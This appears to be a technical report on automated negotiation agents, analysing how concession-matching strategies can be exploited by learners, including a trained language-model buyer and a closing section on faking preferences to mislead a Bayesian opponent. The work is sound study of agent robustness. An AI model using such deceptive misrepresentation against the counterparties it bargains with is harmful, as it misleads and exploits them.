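The agent first classifies each move by its effect on both parties. It knows the effect on itself and estimates the effect on the opponent. In the three-issue example, suppose the learner demands Y and Z, so its offer is (5,3).

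| The learner's next demand | Change for the learner | Change for the agent | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z and half of Y | −1 | +1 | concession |
| Y, Z and half of X | +0.5 | −1.5 | selfish |
| X and Z | −1 | −1 | unfortunate |
| X and Z, then back to Y and Z | +1 | +1 | fortunate (the second step) |

An agent that looks only at its own utility sees the last column of changes but not the middle one. It can't tell the concession from the fortunate move, since it gains 1 from each. It treats the unfortunate move as a small retreat that deserves punishment, even though the learner has also hurt itself and probably made a mistake. In Lee and Chang's simulations of two-issue talks, such misreadings may have helped start the spirals in which matchers punished each other.

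In its second step, the agent mirrors the learner's move by swapping the two parties' gains and losses. When the learner first gives up X, it loses 1 and the agent gains 3. The mirrored reply must therefore lose the agent 1 and gain the learner 3, so the agent concedes Z. Halving Y then takes them to the Nash point of (4,4).

In the third step, the agent moves to the estimated Pareto frontier by looking for an offer that is worth as much to itself as the mirrored one but better for the opponent. Suppose the agent's own offer stands at (3,5) when the learner makes the unfortunate move in the table. Mirroring alone would take the agent to (2,4). Moving to the frontier changes this to (4,4), so the agent responds to the mistake with an offer that is better for the opponent instead of retaliating.

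But the same step can give the learner all the gain from trading issues. Suppose the learner, after demanding everything, offers to split every issue in half. This lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the agent's by 3. The mirrored reply is also an even split, worth (3,3). The agent then looks for an offer the learner would like better, and the best one that leaves the agent with 3 is (5,3). If the agent makes that offer instead of accepting the learner's, the learner gets the whole gain without hiding or misrepresenting anything. The agent recognised the concession correctly, but it had no target above 3 to hold out for.

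Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov tested the Mirroring Strategy in a tournament with four rivals and five negotiation domains, and had 42 people negotiate with it. They left its exploitability to future work. This gap is important because resisting exploitation is one of the strategy's two purposes, and an agent can do well against ordinary opponents while remaining predictable to one that studies its rule.

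### Aiming for the Nash point

Nice Tit for Tat divides the gains differently. It measures concessions in its own utility, as plain matching does, but rescales them so that the two sides meet at the estimated Nash point. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of an opponent whose offer has come 70% of the way to that point, which the agent answers with an offer 30% short of it from the other side.

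Let $M$ be the agent's maximum utility and $N$ its utility at the estimated Nash point. If the opponent's first offer was worth $v_0$ to the agent and its latest is worth $v$, the agent asks for

$$M - \frac{v - v_0}{N - v_0}(M - N)$$

The fraction is the opponent's progress toward the Nash point. When it reaches 1, the agent's demand has also fallen to $N$. Under plain matching, the agent would lower its demand by the full $v - v_0$, which leads to half of $M$ if the opponent began by offering nothing.

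In the three-issue example, $M$ is 6, $N$ is 4 and $v_0$ is 0. The learner's offer of X is worth 3, which is 75% of the way from 0 to 4, so the agent moves 75% of the way from 6 to 4 and asks for 4.5. It uses the Bayesian model again to pick the best offer for the learner at that level. The agent keeps X and three quarters of Y, and the learner gets Z and the remaining quarter of Y.

| The learner's offer to the agent | Its value to the agent | Plain matcher asks for | Nice Tit for Tat asks for |
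|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| half of X | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| X and half of Y | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The plain matcher would already have accepted the offer of X. Against Nice Tit for Tat, the learner also has to give up half of Y, which brings the deal to the Nash point. If the estimate is right and the agent holds to its target, the learner can no longer succeed by conceding only the issue it cares little about. The agent has to know what the fair deal is worth, but it doesn't have to judge how much the learner gave up with each concession.

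The competition version departed from this formula by aiming for slightly more than the Nash point in very cooperative scenarios. It also made larger concessions when the negotiation covered many possible deals, when delay reduced the payoff, or when time was running out. It was "nice" in a stronger sense than Axelrod's, because if the opponent retreated, the agent assumed this was a mistake and waited for a better offer instead of retaliating.

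This last feature removes a protection that absolute matching has, because an opponent can withdraw a concession it made to Nice Tit for Tat and keep what it has already received. But it can't gain more by making the same concession again if the agent measures progress from the opponent's first offer to its best one so far.

#### When to accept

Nice Tit for Tat accepts an offer that is better for it than the one it was about to make. Early on, this means it insists on a fair share. If the two sides still disagree when time is short, it accepts an offer that it doesn't expect the opponent to improve on before the deadline.

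The late standard prevents many failed negotiations, and an agent without it can fail to reach a deal. Buron and colleagues built a version of Nice Tit for Tat for negotiations with no known deadline, such as a supplier selling its unpaid invoices to a bank. They kept the Bayesian model and the Nash target, but had the agent accept only offers at least as good for it as the one it would make next. The agent never reached a deal with an opponent that planned its offers using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the negotiation.

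Neither Nice Tit for Tat nor the tree-search agent would concede enough to reach a deal. An inspection of Nice Tit for Tat's internal state also showed that it had overestimated the utility it would receive at the Nash point. A likely reason is that its model assumes utility is a weighted sum, while utilities in this domain, which had ten issues and ten billion possible deals, were non-linear. A plain matcher in the same tests reached agreements with the tree-search agent after about 34 offers on average. A target above the real Nash point can thus prevent a deal, and without a deadline nothing lowers the target.

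### Nice Tit for Tat in competition

The 2011 ANAC contest drew 18 agents, eight of which reached the final. Each negotiation lasted up to three minutes, and in half of the final's eight scenarios, deals lost value as time passed. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, repeated the final 30 times to get more reliable averages.

Nice Tit for Tat came seventh in the qualifying round, with an average utility of 0.686 against the winner's 0.756. It also came seventh of the eight agents in the final, with 0.678. HardHeaded won the final with 0.749 by conceding very little until late in the talks. The agents in fourth to sixth place scored 0.680 or 0.681, which was statistically indistinguishable from Nice Tit for Tat's score, so its rank makes the result look worse than it was.

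Averages for each pairing show more of what happened.

| Opponent | Nice Tit for Tat's utility | Opponent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.836 | 0.718 |
| Gahboninho | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| AgentK2 | 0.683 | 0.793 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.662 | 0.639 |
| HardHeaded | 0.642 | 0.764 |
| a copy of itself | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.578 | 0.550 |

The agent averaged only 0.634 against its own copy, less than it got against Gahboninho. This is surprising, because two agents that both aim for a fair and efficient deal should do well together. Perhaps each waits for the other to concede, and they lose value to delay.

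AgentK2 gained the most from facing Nice Tit for Tat, although it had no model of its opponent's preferences. It predicted the best offer it could expect and made random offers above a falling target. If a player switched from Nice Tit for Tat to AgentK2 while its opponent kept using Nice Tit for Tat, the player's score would rise from 0.634 to 0.793 and the opponent's from 0.634 to 0.683. By the two measures used for the three-issue example, the switch brings the player a large gain without adding to its opponent's shortfall.

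#### Missing the target

Nice Tit for Tat often failed to reach the Nash point it was aiming for. In a car-buying scenario with no penalty for delay, the geometric mean of the two sides' utilities at that point is 0.935. Each agent played both sides, so one that always reached the Nash point would have averaged at least 0.935. Nice Tit for Tat averaged 0.786, the lowest of the eight agents, while HardHeaded averaged 0.958.

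In the largest scenario, about electricity use, the corresponding figures were 0.687 at the Nash point and 0.509 for Nice Tit for Tat. Some of this shortfall may come from negotiations that ended without a deal. The rest must come from deals worse for the agent than the Nash point, whether because it estimated the point badly or because it conceded as the deadline approached.

The concession rates support the second explanation. On a scale from 0 (conceding nothing) to 1 (giving in completely), Nice Tit for Tat conceded 0.17 to Conceder Linear and 0.88 to Hardliner, which never concedes. An agent that matches concessions should concede more to Conceder Linear than to Hardliner. Nice Tit for Tat's designers wrote that it was tough with hardheaded opponents and nice to those that conceded. They cited the earlier study of the 2010 agents, but that study had measured Simple Nice Tit for Tat.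 The finished agent had a Nash target that limited its generosity to conceders and a response to time pressure that made it give in to stubborn opponents.

Baarslag and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to win to its "niceness", meaning its willingness to adapt to the opponent's demands. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gahboninho had similar concession rates (0.22 against Conceder Linear and 0.91 against Hardliner) and came second. Gahboninho first tested whether its opponent responded to pressure. It conceded almost nothing if the opponent was giving way, and became more flexible only if the opponent held firm.

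#### Its place in the equilibria

The same researchers also looked for empirical equilibria among the finalists. When eight agents could each choose any of the eight strategies, the only stable combination was seven copies of Gahboninho and one Nice Tit for Tat. A series of profitable switches led to this combination from 37% of all possible starting combinations. The other 63% led to a cycle in which agents never stopped switching.

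Nice Tit for Tat appears in the equilibrium because it was the best reply to Gahboninho, scoring 0.716 where a second Gahboninho would have scored 0.713. With only two players, no pair of strategies was stable. AgentK2 was the best reply to Nice Tit for Tat, Gahboninho was the best reply to AgentK2, and Nice Tit for Tat was the best reply to Gahboninho. Nice Tit for Tat was therefore useful against some opponents, but if both players used it, each could do better by switching to AgentK2.

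### A matcher that checks whether it has learned enough

A later design addresses some of these problems by relying on its preference model only after it has seen enough offers. *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a "social agent" that tries to get a good deal for both sides. It infers preferences from how often the opponent asks for each outcome, rather than by Bayesian updating, and gives more weight to issues on which the opponent's requests stay the same while the opponent concedes on others.

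During the first third of the negotiation, the agent rejects every offer and collects information. Once it has received at least 5% of all possible deals as offers, it starts proposing the deal with the largest estimated product of the two utilities, as long as that deal meets the agent's own target. If the opponent reveals too little, the agent keeps exploring, and in the last tenth of the negotiation it makes offers that resemble the best one it has received. In the final moments, it proposes that best offer or accepts any offer that is at least as good.

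The target follows a new version of tit-for-tat. Instead of comparing single offers, the agent divides the opponent's offers into groups of 25 and takes the median value, to itself, of the best fifth of each group. It then lowers its target by

$$\Delta = \min(0.03,\ M_r - M_p)$$

where $M_r$ is the figure for the latest group and $M_p$ is the highest figure for any earlier group. The target never drops below the value of the best offer received. Using groups keeps the agent from reacting to one odd offer, and the cap of 0.03 prevents sudden large concessions.

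The cap limits how far the agent lowers its target after a concession, but not how far it raises it after a retreat. Suppose the opponent's best offers rise from 0.3 to 0.5 between two groups. The agent lowers its target by only 0.03, and in the next group the improvement is no longer new, so the agent never matches the remaining 0.17. An opponent that raised its offers by 0.02 per group would receive the full 0.2 over ten groups, so a generous opponent does better by conceding slowly. If the opponent's offers fall back from 0.5 to 0.3, $\Delta$ is −0.2 and the target immediately rises by 0.2, more than it fell after the concession. It rises again after every group in which the offers stay low, until it reaches its maximum of 1.

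#### Results against other agents

The researchers ran the social agent against seven leading agents from the 2010, 2011 and 2012 contests in six domains, with 120 negotiations for each pair. The social agent had the highest average utility, at 0.81, followed by CUHK Agent, the winner for discounted domains in 2012, at 0.79. Its deals were also the closest to the Nash point, at an average distance of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the next best agent.

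Part of its advantage came from always reaching a deal. HardHeaded failed to agree in 8% of its negotiations, and The Negotiator Reloaded, a strong entrant from 2012, failed in 12.5%. When two copies of The Negotiator Reloaded met, more than a quarter of their negotiations failed. Among firm agents, an agent that responds to concessions and accepts a reasonable deal before the deadline can earn more than its rivals without outbargaining them.

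Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues then used these scores to look for equilibria in a game where two players each choose an agent. The only equilibrium without random choices pairs the social agent, which scores 0.77, with The Negotiator Reloaded, which scores 0.82. The social agent gets the smaller share, but it is still the best reply to The Negotiator Reloaded because every alternative scores 0.64 or less against that opponent.

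They also found four equilibria in which players choose at random. In three of these, both players use the social agent at least half the time (72%, 77% and 50%). In the fourth, one player uses it 92% of the time and the other never does.

These scores also roughly measure how much an opponent could gain by adapting. Two social agents playing each other get 0.79 each. A player that switched to the best of the other seven strategies would get 0.82, a gain of 0.03, and its social opponent would get between 0.77 and 0.80. The gain available against Nice Tit for Tat was larger, at 0.16, though the domains and rivals were different. Both gains are lower limits on what a learner could achieve, since none of these rivals had trained against the agent it was facing.

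## What happened when learners were trained against matching opponents

Researchers can test how much a matching agent can lose by training a learner against it. In 2020, Chang did this with two versions of tit-for-tat, using the weights from the three-issue example, where the fair benchmark is the Nash point of (4,4). The learner's bids converged on (5,3) against one version and settled close to (4,4) against the other, which estimated the learner's preferences. The preference model may have protected the second version, but the two experiments also differed in whether they penalized delay, which could explain the result by itself.

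### How Chang trained the learner

The learner consists of two actor-critic neural networks, one that decides whether to accept an offer and one that makes offers. In each network, the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts the reward. When an action earns more reward than predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

The acceptance network takes the opponent's latest offer and the round number and outputs a probability of accepting. The offer network takes the same inputs and outputs a center and a spread for each of the three issues. The learner draws its bid at random around those centers. The spreads shrink during training, so the learner experiments widely at first and bids more consistently later.

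The talks last at most 20 rounds. The learner's reward is the deal's value to it, or −1 if the talks reach the deadline without a deal. In each round of the tit-for-tat experiments, the matching agent bids first, and the learner either accepts or makes a counteroffer. The matching agent never accepts a bid, so only the learner can end the talks with a deal.

The first opponent uses relative tit-for-tat and applies the percentage rule to each issue separately. The second uses what Chang calls Bayesian tit-for-tat. This opponent measures the learner's concession in terms of the opponent's own utility and changes its target in proportion. It then picks the offer that seems best for the learner among those that meet the target.

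Despite its name, this agent lacks the prior probabilities and likelihoods that full Bayesian learning requires. It estimates the learner's weights by averaging the learner's demands. If the learner first demands everything and then only Y and Z, the estimated weights are 1, 2.5 and 2.5, while the true weights are 1, 2 and 3. The estimate can't separate Y from Z, but this does no harm here because the agent values Z less than Y and so gives up Z first, which is also what the learner wants.

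### What the learner did

The experiment with relative tit-for-tat had no penalty for delay. The learner's bids converged on (5,3), where the learner keeps Y and Z and gives up X. But the matching agent couldn't accept those bids, so every deal was one of the matching agent's own offers. Chang reports that these offers moved away from the Pareto frontier because the matching agent conceded X, the issue it values most and the learner values least.

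An agent that matches concessions issue by issue would produce this pattern. When the learner concedes on X, the agent also concedes on X, and they miss the trade that would help both. Chang instead attributes the pattern to the agent measuring concessions in its own utility. But an agent that measured whole offers this way could have repaid a concession on X with concessions on Y and Z, and that exchange makes the (5,3) deal reachable. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of that attack.

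Chang gives only one figure for the learner's utility, which is that it was greater than 3. A deal worth just over 3 to the learner could give the matching agent almost 5, if the learner receives Z and a very small share of Y, or slightly less than 1, if the learner receives X, Y and a very small share of Z. The first deal would leave the agent better off than at the Nash point, and the second would leave it worse off by more than 3. Chang plots the results against both matching agents but gives no table of both sides' utilities.

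The learner also asked for Y and Z when it faced opponents that don't match. Against an agent that conceded at a constant rate, the learner that drew its bids from a normal distribution reached deals clustered around (5,3), with an average reward of 4.99. With these weights, X is the natural issue to give up to any opponent, so bidding (5,3) is weak evidence that the learner had learned the matching rule.

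Delay did reduce the value of a deal in the experiment with Bayesian tit-for-tat. The learner first bid more or less at random, and its bids then drifted toward (5,3) as before. By epoch 1,450, it was reaching deals near the Nash point in only four moves, a speed that Chang attributes to this discounting.

### Impatience or the preference model

Chang concludes that the learner exploits relative tit-for-tat but cooperates with the Bayesian version. This conclusion is questionable because the Bayesian agent still measures concessions in its own utility, and such an agent can end up at (5,3) even with a perfect model.

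Impatience alone can determine where the learner stops. Suppose the agent knows the learner's weights exactly, opens by demanding everything, and lowers its demand by half a unit each round because the learner keeps conceding half a unit. Its offers then move along the Pareto frontier. The last three columns give each offer's discounted value to the learner, with discount factors of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.85 per round.

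| Round | Offer (learner, agent) | Value at 0.95 | Value at 0.88 | Value at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3, 5) | 2.71 | 2.32 | **2.17** |
| 3 | (3.5, 4.5) | 3.00 | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 3.26 | **2.40** | 2.09 |
| 5 | (4.5, 3.5) | 3.48 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| 6 | (5, 3) | **3.68** | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| 7 | (5.17, 2.5) | 3.61 | 2.11 | 1.66 |

The agent follows the same rule and has the same perfect model in every column, but the learner's best stopping point moves from (5,3) to (4,4) to (3,5) as the learner becomes less patient. All three discount factors are within the range Chang used in other experiments. With no discounting, the learner would do best to keep going past (5,3), because the agent can't end the talks by accepting.

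The model may still have contributed, because it makes the agent's early concessions more attractive. In the table, the agent first gives up one unit by conceding Z, which is worth 3 to the learner. If it conceded X first, the same sacrifice would give the learner only a third of a unit, which even an impatient learner would have little reason to accept. A fair result could therefore come from the model improving the early offers combined with the discount giving the learner a reason to accept one.

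Separating these effects requires four experiments that use the same matching rule, run with and without the model, and with and without discounting in each case. Chang ran only two combinations, and they used different matching rules. One rule applied to each issue separately and the other to the whole offer.

#### A learner that may have missed the best attack

Since the matching agent can't accept, the learner can safely offer it anything. Suppose the Bayesian agent opens by demanding everything and the learner offers half of Z, worth 0.5 to the agent. The learner then offers everything, worth 6, which the agent would accept in an ordinary negotiation. Relative matching instead multiplies the agent's demand by 0.5/6, reducing it from 6 to 0.5. If its model is accurate, the agent now asks for only a sixth of X, and the learner accepts a deal worth 5.83. Even after three rounds of discounting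 at 0.88, this is worth 3.98, far more than any offer in the table.

A learner that settled near (4,4) had therefore not found the best reply to the rule. One likely reason is that its networks received the opponent's latest offer but not the learner's own previous bid. A matching agent responds to the change between two of the learner's bids, so the learner will struggle to plan the second without information about the first. Chang suggests giving the networks earlier moves in future work.

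The learner also had trouble timing its acceptance. Against a time-dependent opponent whose demand falls from everything to nothing, Chang calculates the best moment exactly. With a deadline $T$, a discount factor $d$ and an opponent whose pace is $c$, accepting at time $t$ is worth

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/c} d^{\,t}$$

This is highest at $t = -1/(c \ln d)$, or at the deadline if that comes sooner. Across opponents with different paces, the acceptance network missed the best moment by an average of 1 to 12 rounds, and it tended to accept early. A learner that accepts early could stop at (4,4) even when it would do better to wait for (5,3).

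The experiments also used only one pair of preferences, which Chang lists as a weakness, since three issues can be ranked in six ways. If both sides had the same ranking, the learner would have no issue to trade that mattered less to it than to its opponent, and there would be nothing to learn from a preference model.

### Learners that could see their own concessions

In *RLBOA*, Bakker, Hammond and colleagues (2019) gave their learner more information about the negotiation and published its scores against two matching agents. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it with experience. They divided the learner's utility into ten bands and the time into five. The learner's inputs are the time and the utility bands of each side's last two bids.

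After its opening bid, the learner can only move its target up one band, down one band, or keep it the same. A simple model then counts how often the opponent asks for each outcome and picks the offer in that band that the opponent would probably like most. A fixed rule accepts any offer at least as good as the learner's next bid.

Both matching agents use the averaged rule on utility, with windows of one and two moves, and neither has a preference model. Bakker and colleagues identified the best attack in advance, which is to make offers that keep improving for the opponent while giving up as little utility as possible. This is a general form of the cheap-issue attack. They compared the matching agents with two agents on fixed schedules, one linear and one Boulware.

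The learner played six scenarios, each with between 256 and 46,656 possible deals. The parties' interests were fairly compatible in three scenarios and strongly opposed in the other three. The table averages the published scores over the six scenarios and over which side bid first. Delay did not reduce the value of a deal.

| Opponent | Learner trained on this opponent | Learner trained on all four opponents |
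|---|---|---|
| Averaged tit-for-tat, window of 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Averaged tit-for-tat, window of 2 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Linear schedule | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Boulware schedule | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The learner got less from agents that matched its concessions than from agents that conceded on a schedule. It could beat a schedule by asking for nearly everything and waiting, but that gains nothing against an agent that only matches.

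Bakker and colleagues don't report the opponents' utilities or the Nash points, but they do give the distance between each scenario's best compromise and an ideal deal worth 1 to both sides. If that compromise is worth the same to both sides, each gets about 0.80 in the compatible scenarios and 0.63 in the opposed ones, or 0.71 overall. By this rough benchmark, the learner trained on a single opponent gained 0.05 to 0.07 more than an even share from the matching agents, and 0.17 to 0.20 more from the schedules. The compromises may not be even, so the comparison between opponents is more reliable than the size of each gain.

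The learners that trained on all four opponents scored zero in 4 of 24 tests against the matchers, all in opposed scenarios, and never scored zero against opponents that followed a schedule. They had learned to stay in a high band, which works well against an opponent that concedes anyway. In the smallest opposed scenario, each band contains few deals, so the learner had little room to improve its offers to the opponent without moving down a band, and the matching agent had no concessions to match.

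Bidding first also helped against matching agents. Learners trained against one of these agents averaged 0.83 when they bid first and 0.72 when they bid second. Against the schedules, the order made almost no difference. A test in which the same side always bids first could therefore misrepresent how exploitable a matching agent is.

#### Training against several simple opponents

Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021), in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, trained separate strategies against a random agent, a Boulware agent and a "naive" tit-for-tat agent. Their method, soft actor-critic, rewards the learner for good deals and for varying its behavior, which makes it harder for an opponent to predict. The learner receives the last three offers from each side, measured in its own utility, and chooses how much to ask for next. During a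 negotiation, a classifier estimates which training opponent the other side most resembles, and the agent switches to the strategy for that opponent.

The strategy trained against tit-for-tat did at least 10% better against the random agent than the strategy trained against the random agent itself, so it replaced that strategy. Sengupta and colleagues trained the finished agent in only one of 18 domains, but across all 18 it averaged 25% more utility than the best of seven leading competition agents.

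The study doesn't report the learner's score against tit-for-tat separately, so it can't establish how much the learner took from a matching agent. It also left out discounting and set both reservation values to zero. The results might have been different with an impatient learner or a matcher that had a good alternative to a deal.

Training can also turn a learner into something like a matcher. For the bachelor's dissertation *Learning a Latent Representation of the Opponent in Automated Negotiation*, Gaghi trained an agent that tracks how much more it has conceded than its opponent. The agent learned to concede by around 5% once its opponent began to concede, and to hold firm against an opponent that didn't. Gaghi suggests that this behavior was tit-for-tat. The agent had higher average utility than a time-dependent agent against six of nine test opponents, but in its worst pairing it reached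 a deal in only 78% of negotiations.

### Counterparts that can refuse

The learner that Yasumura and colleagues built in 2009 also tracked the balance of concessions, but its opponents followed fixed schedules or were learners themselves, and none used tit-for-tat. The experiments still help us judge matching agents because they varied how the opponent could respond to a learner that conceded little.

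When the opponent couldn't break off the talks, the learner learned to concede little, and the opponent did badly. Adding a deadline narrowed the gap in utility, but many negotiations still failed even after long training. Because the penalty for failure came only at the end, it was hard for the learner to correct its stubborn early moves.

Yasumura and colleagues then let the opponent leave the negotiation early. The opponent projected the trend in the learner's offers to the deadline and left if the predicted deal was worth less than its reservation value. Failed negotiations first rose and then fell as training continued, and the final deals were more even. When two learners with this option trained against each other, their utilities ended up less than 0.1 apart.

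Chang saw a similar effect when two networks trained together on the three-issue problem, one making offers and the other accepting or rejecting them. At first, the responding network accepted whatever it was offered, and the offering network kept most of the value. Around epoch 1,600, the responding network began to let some talks end without a deal. Both networks' rewards dropped sharply, and the offering network then conceded more. Chang compares this to a non-credible threat, which a rational player wouldn't carry out because it would also hurt them.

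A frozen matching agent can't learn such a response. A designer who wants it to leave when the learner's concessions are too small has to build that in and accept that some possible deals will fail. The rule that Yasumura and colleagues used compares the predicted deal with the reservation value, so it wouldn't stop the attack that ends at (5,3). The matching agent gets 3 from that deal and would get zero from leaving.

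### Language models that learn to bargain

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. The seller stayed fixed throughout training but didn't follow a matching formula. Software rejected any move by the seller that broke its cost limit, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller mistakenly selling below cost.

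When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it captured:

$$R = \frac{B - P}{B - C}$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price. A buyer that pays its whole budget gets 0, and one that pays only the seller's cost gets 1. At the Nash point, each side gets half of $B - C$. The buyer also gets 0 if talks fail, and loses 1 if it bids above its budget.

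The buyer's strategy went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with much lower bids. By about the twelfth round, its bids were so low that many negotiations failed. It then raised its opening bids somewhat, and the deal rate recovered. From about the thirtieth round, it lowered them again but still reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible.

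In one example from the test products, the buyer's budget was 56 dollars. The untrained model opened at 50 and went straight to 56 when the seller asked for 60. The trained model opened at 10, moved to 25 and then 30, and told the seller it could go no higher, and they agreed on 30.

The buyer had rediscovered the extreme opening, the same move that works against relative and absolute matching. On its completed deals with the training seller, it captured 84% of the surplus, compared with about 24% for the untrained model. The first 26 percentage points of that gain brought the buyer up to an even split, so only the other 34, which came out of the seller's fair share, were exploitation.

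Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The buyer might also have learned how many low bids this particular seller would tolerate. They tested the buyer against sellers it hadn't met in training, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and versions of the usual seller told to beg, insult or refuse to yield. The table compares the buyer's average reward with GPT-5.4's when GPT-5.4 was the buyer.

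| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging seller | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting seller | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Unyielding seller | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer kept an advantage against every seller, so it had learned more than the quirks of one opponent. But its reward fell by almost half against GPT-5.4, and its deal rate dropped from 92% to 75%. Training against one frozen counterpart measures how much a dedicated opponent could take from that counterpart, but overstates what the same learner would take from others.

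#### Adapting without retraining

Reinforcement learning usually requires a lot of experience. The learners that Bakker and colleagues trained needed between 20,000 and 40,000 negotiations to settle on a strategy. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022) argue in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* that such methods don't suit a single negotiation with an unknown opponent. The need for experience does little to protect a published matching rule, because a learner can train against a copy before the real negotiation begins.

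A language model can also adapt by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built such an agent for a simulation in which six countries bargain over tariffs and trade. After each episode of five simulated years, the agent records which deals worked, how reliable its partners were and what it should try next.

The learner kept notes between episodes and played 20 in a row against a fixed opponent that kept none. Its score for the health of its own countries' economies rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three. A version that lost its notes between episodes started at 58.4 and reached only 65.2. Experience with a fixed opponent therefore made a clear difference within 20 episodes.

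Kong and colleagues measure success by the agent's own economies, but countries in the simulation can gain together from better trade, so the score doesn't show whether the agent exploited anyone. The opponent also wasn't a concession matcher. The experiment is useful for testing matchers mainly because of its design, which included a version without the feature under study and gave every version the same starting conditions and order of episodes.

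### A test for a matching agent

These studies suggest a way to test how much an opponent could take from a matching agent. The tester knows both sides' true utilities, which the agents don't, so the tester can calculate the Nash point for every negotiation.

1. **Freeze the agent.** Fix its matching rule, preference model, limits and acceptance rule as they will be in use. If the agent remembers earlier negotiations in use, it should do so in the test.
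2. **Measure plain play.** Run the agent against an opponent that makes no use of the matching rule. Without this baseline, the tester can't separate exploitation from ordinary good bargaining.
3. **Script the known attacks.** Try extreme openings, concessions on cheap issues, repeated offers after a single concession, and waiting for the deadline. The best result is a minimum that a competent learner should reach.
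4. **Train a new learner from scratch for each setting.** Let it see both sides' recent offers and the time left. If it does worse than a scripted attack, the tester needs a better learner or more training before concluding that the agent is safe.
5. **Change one condition at a time.** Run the talks with no discounting, mild discounting and strong discounting. Vary the opening offers and which side makes the first one. Use issue weights that agree as well as weights that conflict.
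6. **Let both sides accept, then let only one.** A learner can make absurdly generous offers to an agent that has no power to take them. Results from such a test don't carry over to ordinary bargaining.
7. **Test on new negotiations.** Turn off the learner's random exploration and use preferences that it didn't meet in training. Repeat the whole process, including the training, with several random seeds.

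A test of a preference model should compare the agent's performance with and without the model at each level of discounting, keeping the matching rule the same. If the agent does equally well without the model when the learner is impatient, the learner's impatience is protecting the agent, which would be vulnerable to any patient opponent.

The results should include both parties' utilities, the Nash point and the share of negotiations that failed. An average over all negotiations can hide exploitation. Suppose a learner trained on the three-issue example gets (5,3) in 80% of negotiations and no deal in the rest. Its average utility is 4, the same as the fair benchmark, so it seems to have gained nothing. The matching agent's average is 2.4, which could come from poor deals or failed talks. Separate figures for deals and failures are needed to show that the agent got a quarter less than its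 fair share in every deal it made.

The tester should also report utilities before and after discounting, since a quick deal at (4,4) and a slow one at (5,3) can be worth almost the same to the learner but not to the matching agent. The report should include the learner's best result across seeds as well as the average, because an opponent able to train ten learners will use the strongest one. The tester should confirm that best result on fresh negotiations.

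## Misleading a Bayesian opponent about preferences

In the three-issue example, an agent that aims at the estimated Nash point holds out for 4, while a plain matcher settles for 3. But the agent estimates that point from the learner's bids, so the learner can lower the agent's target by bidding as if it had different preferences.

### How false preferences move the Nash point

The calculations for this section's three-issue example are original to this report. They assume that the agent believes the preferences the bids suggest and accepts none of the misleading bids.

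The learner's real weights on X, Y and Z are (1,2,3), and the agent's are (3,2,1). Suppose the learner bids as if its weights were $(4-c,\ 2,\ c)$. Setting $c = 3$ gives the truth, $c = 2$ gives equal weights, and $c = 1$ copies the agent. As long as $c$ is above 1, the agent's estimated Nash point gives the learner Z and a share $y$ of Y, where $y$ maximizes the apparent product

$$(c + 2y)(5 - 2y)$$

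This peaks at $y = (5-c)/4$. The learner's true utility is then $3 + 2y$, and the agent's is $5 - 2y$.

| Weights the learner appears to have | The learner receives | Learner's true utility | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), the truth | Z and half of Y | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2) | Z and three quarters of Y | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| (2.9, 2, 1.1) | Z and 97.5% of Y | 4.95 | 3.05 |
| (3, 2, 1), the agent's weights | Y and Z | 5 | 3 |
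| (3.1, 2, 0.9) | X | 1 | 3 |

When the learner copies the agent's weights, the two sides seem to be dividing a fixed sum, so an even split looks fair. Every deal worth 3 to the agent then has the same apparent product, so the learner has to propose the one it wants, Y and Z. If it exaggerates slightly more, as in the last row, the agent decides that X is the best thing to give the learner. The learner could still ask for Y and Z, but that would contradict the preferences it has been faking.

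No false preferences can push the agent's target below 3. If the estimated Nash point gives the learner $u^*$ and the agent $v^*$, a small step from there toward any other possible deal $(u,v)$ can't raise the product, which means that

$$\frac{u}{u^*} + \frac{v}{v^*} \le 2$$

The agent's favorite deal has $u = 0$ and $v = 6$, so $v^*$ is at least 3. The argument holds only if the issues are divisible, because otherwise the small step might not exist.

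Within that limit, the learner can get whatever deal it likes best. *Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining solution has this problem when one party knows the other's utility function. The liar considers the deals the solution would produce for each type of partner it could pretend to be, picks its favorite, and poses as the type that gets it. Here the learner's favorite is (5,3).

### Making the agent believe it

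One bid is enough to create the false belief under Hindriks and Tykhonov's update rule, with the same two hypotheses and settings as before. The learner first demands everything, then gives up Z instead of X. This reverses the earlier calculation, so the agent's probability for the false weights (3,2,1) rises from 0.5 to 0.985. The bid is fairly safe because it offers the agent only Z, worth 1, while the agent is still asking for much more.

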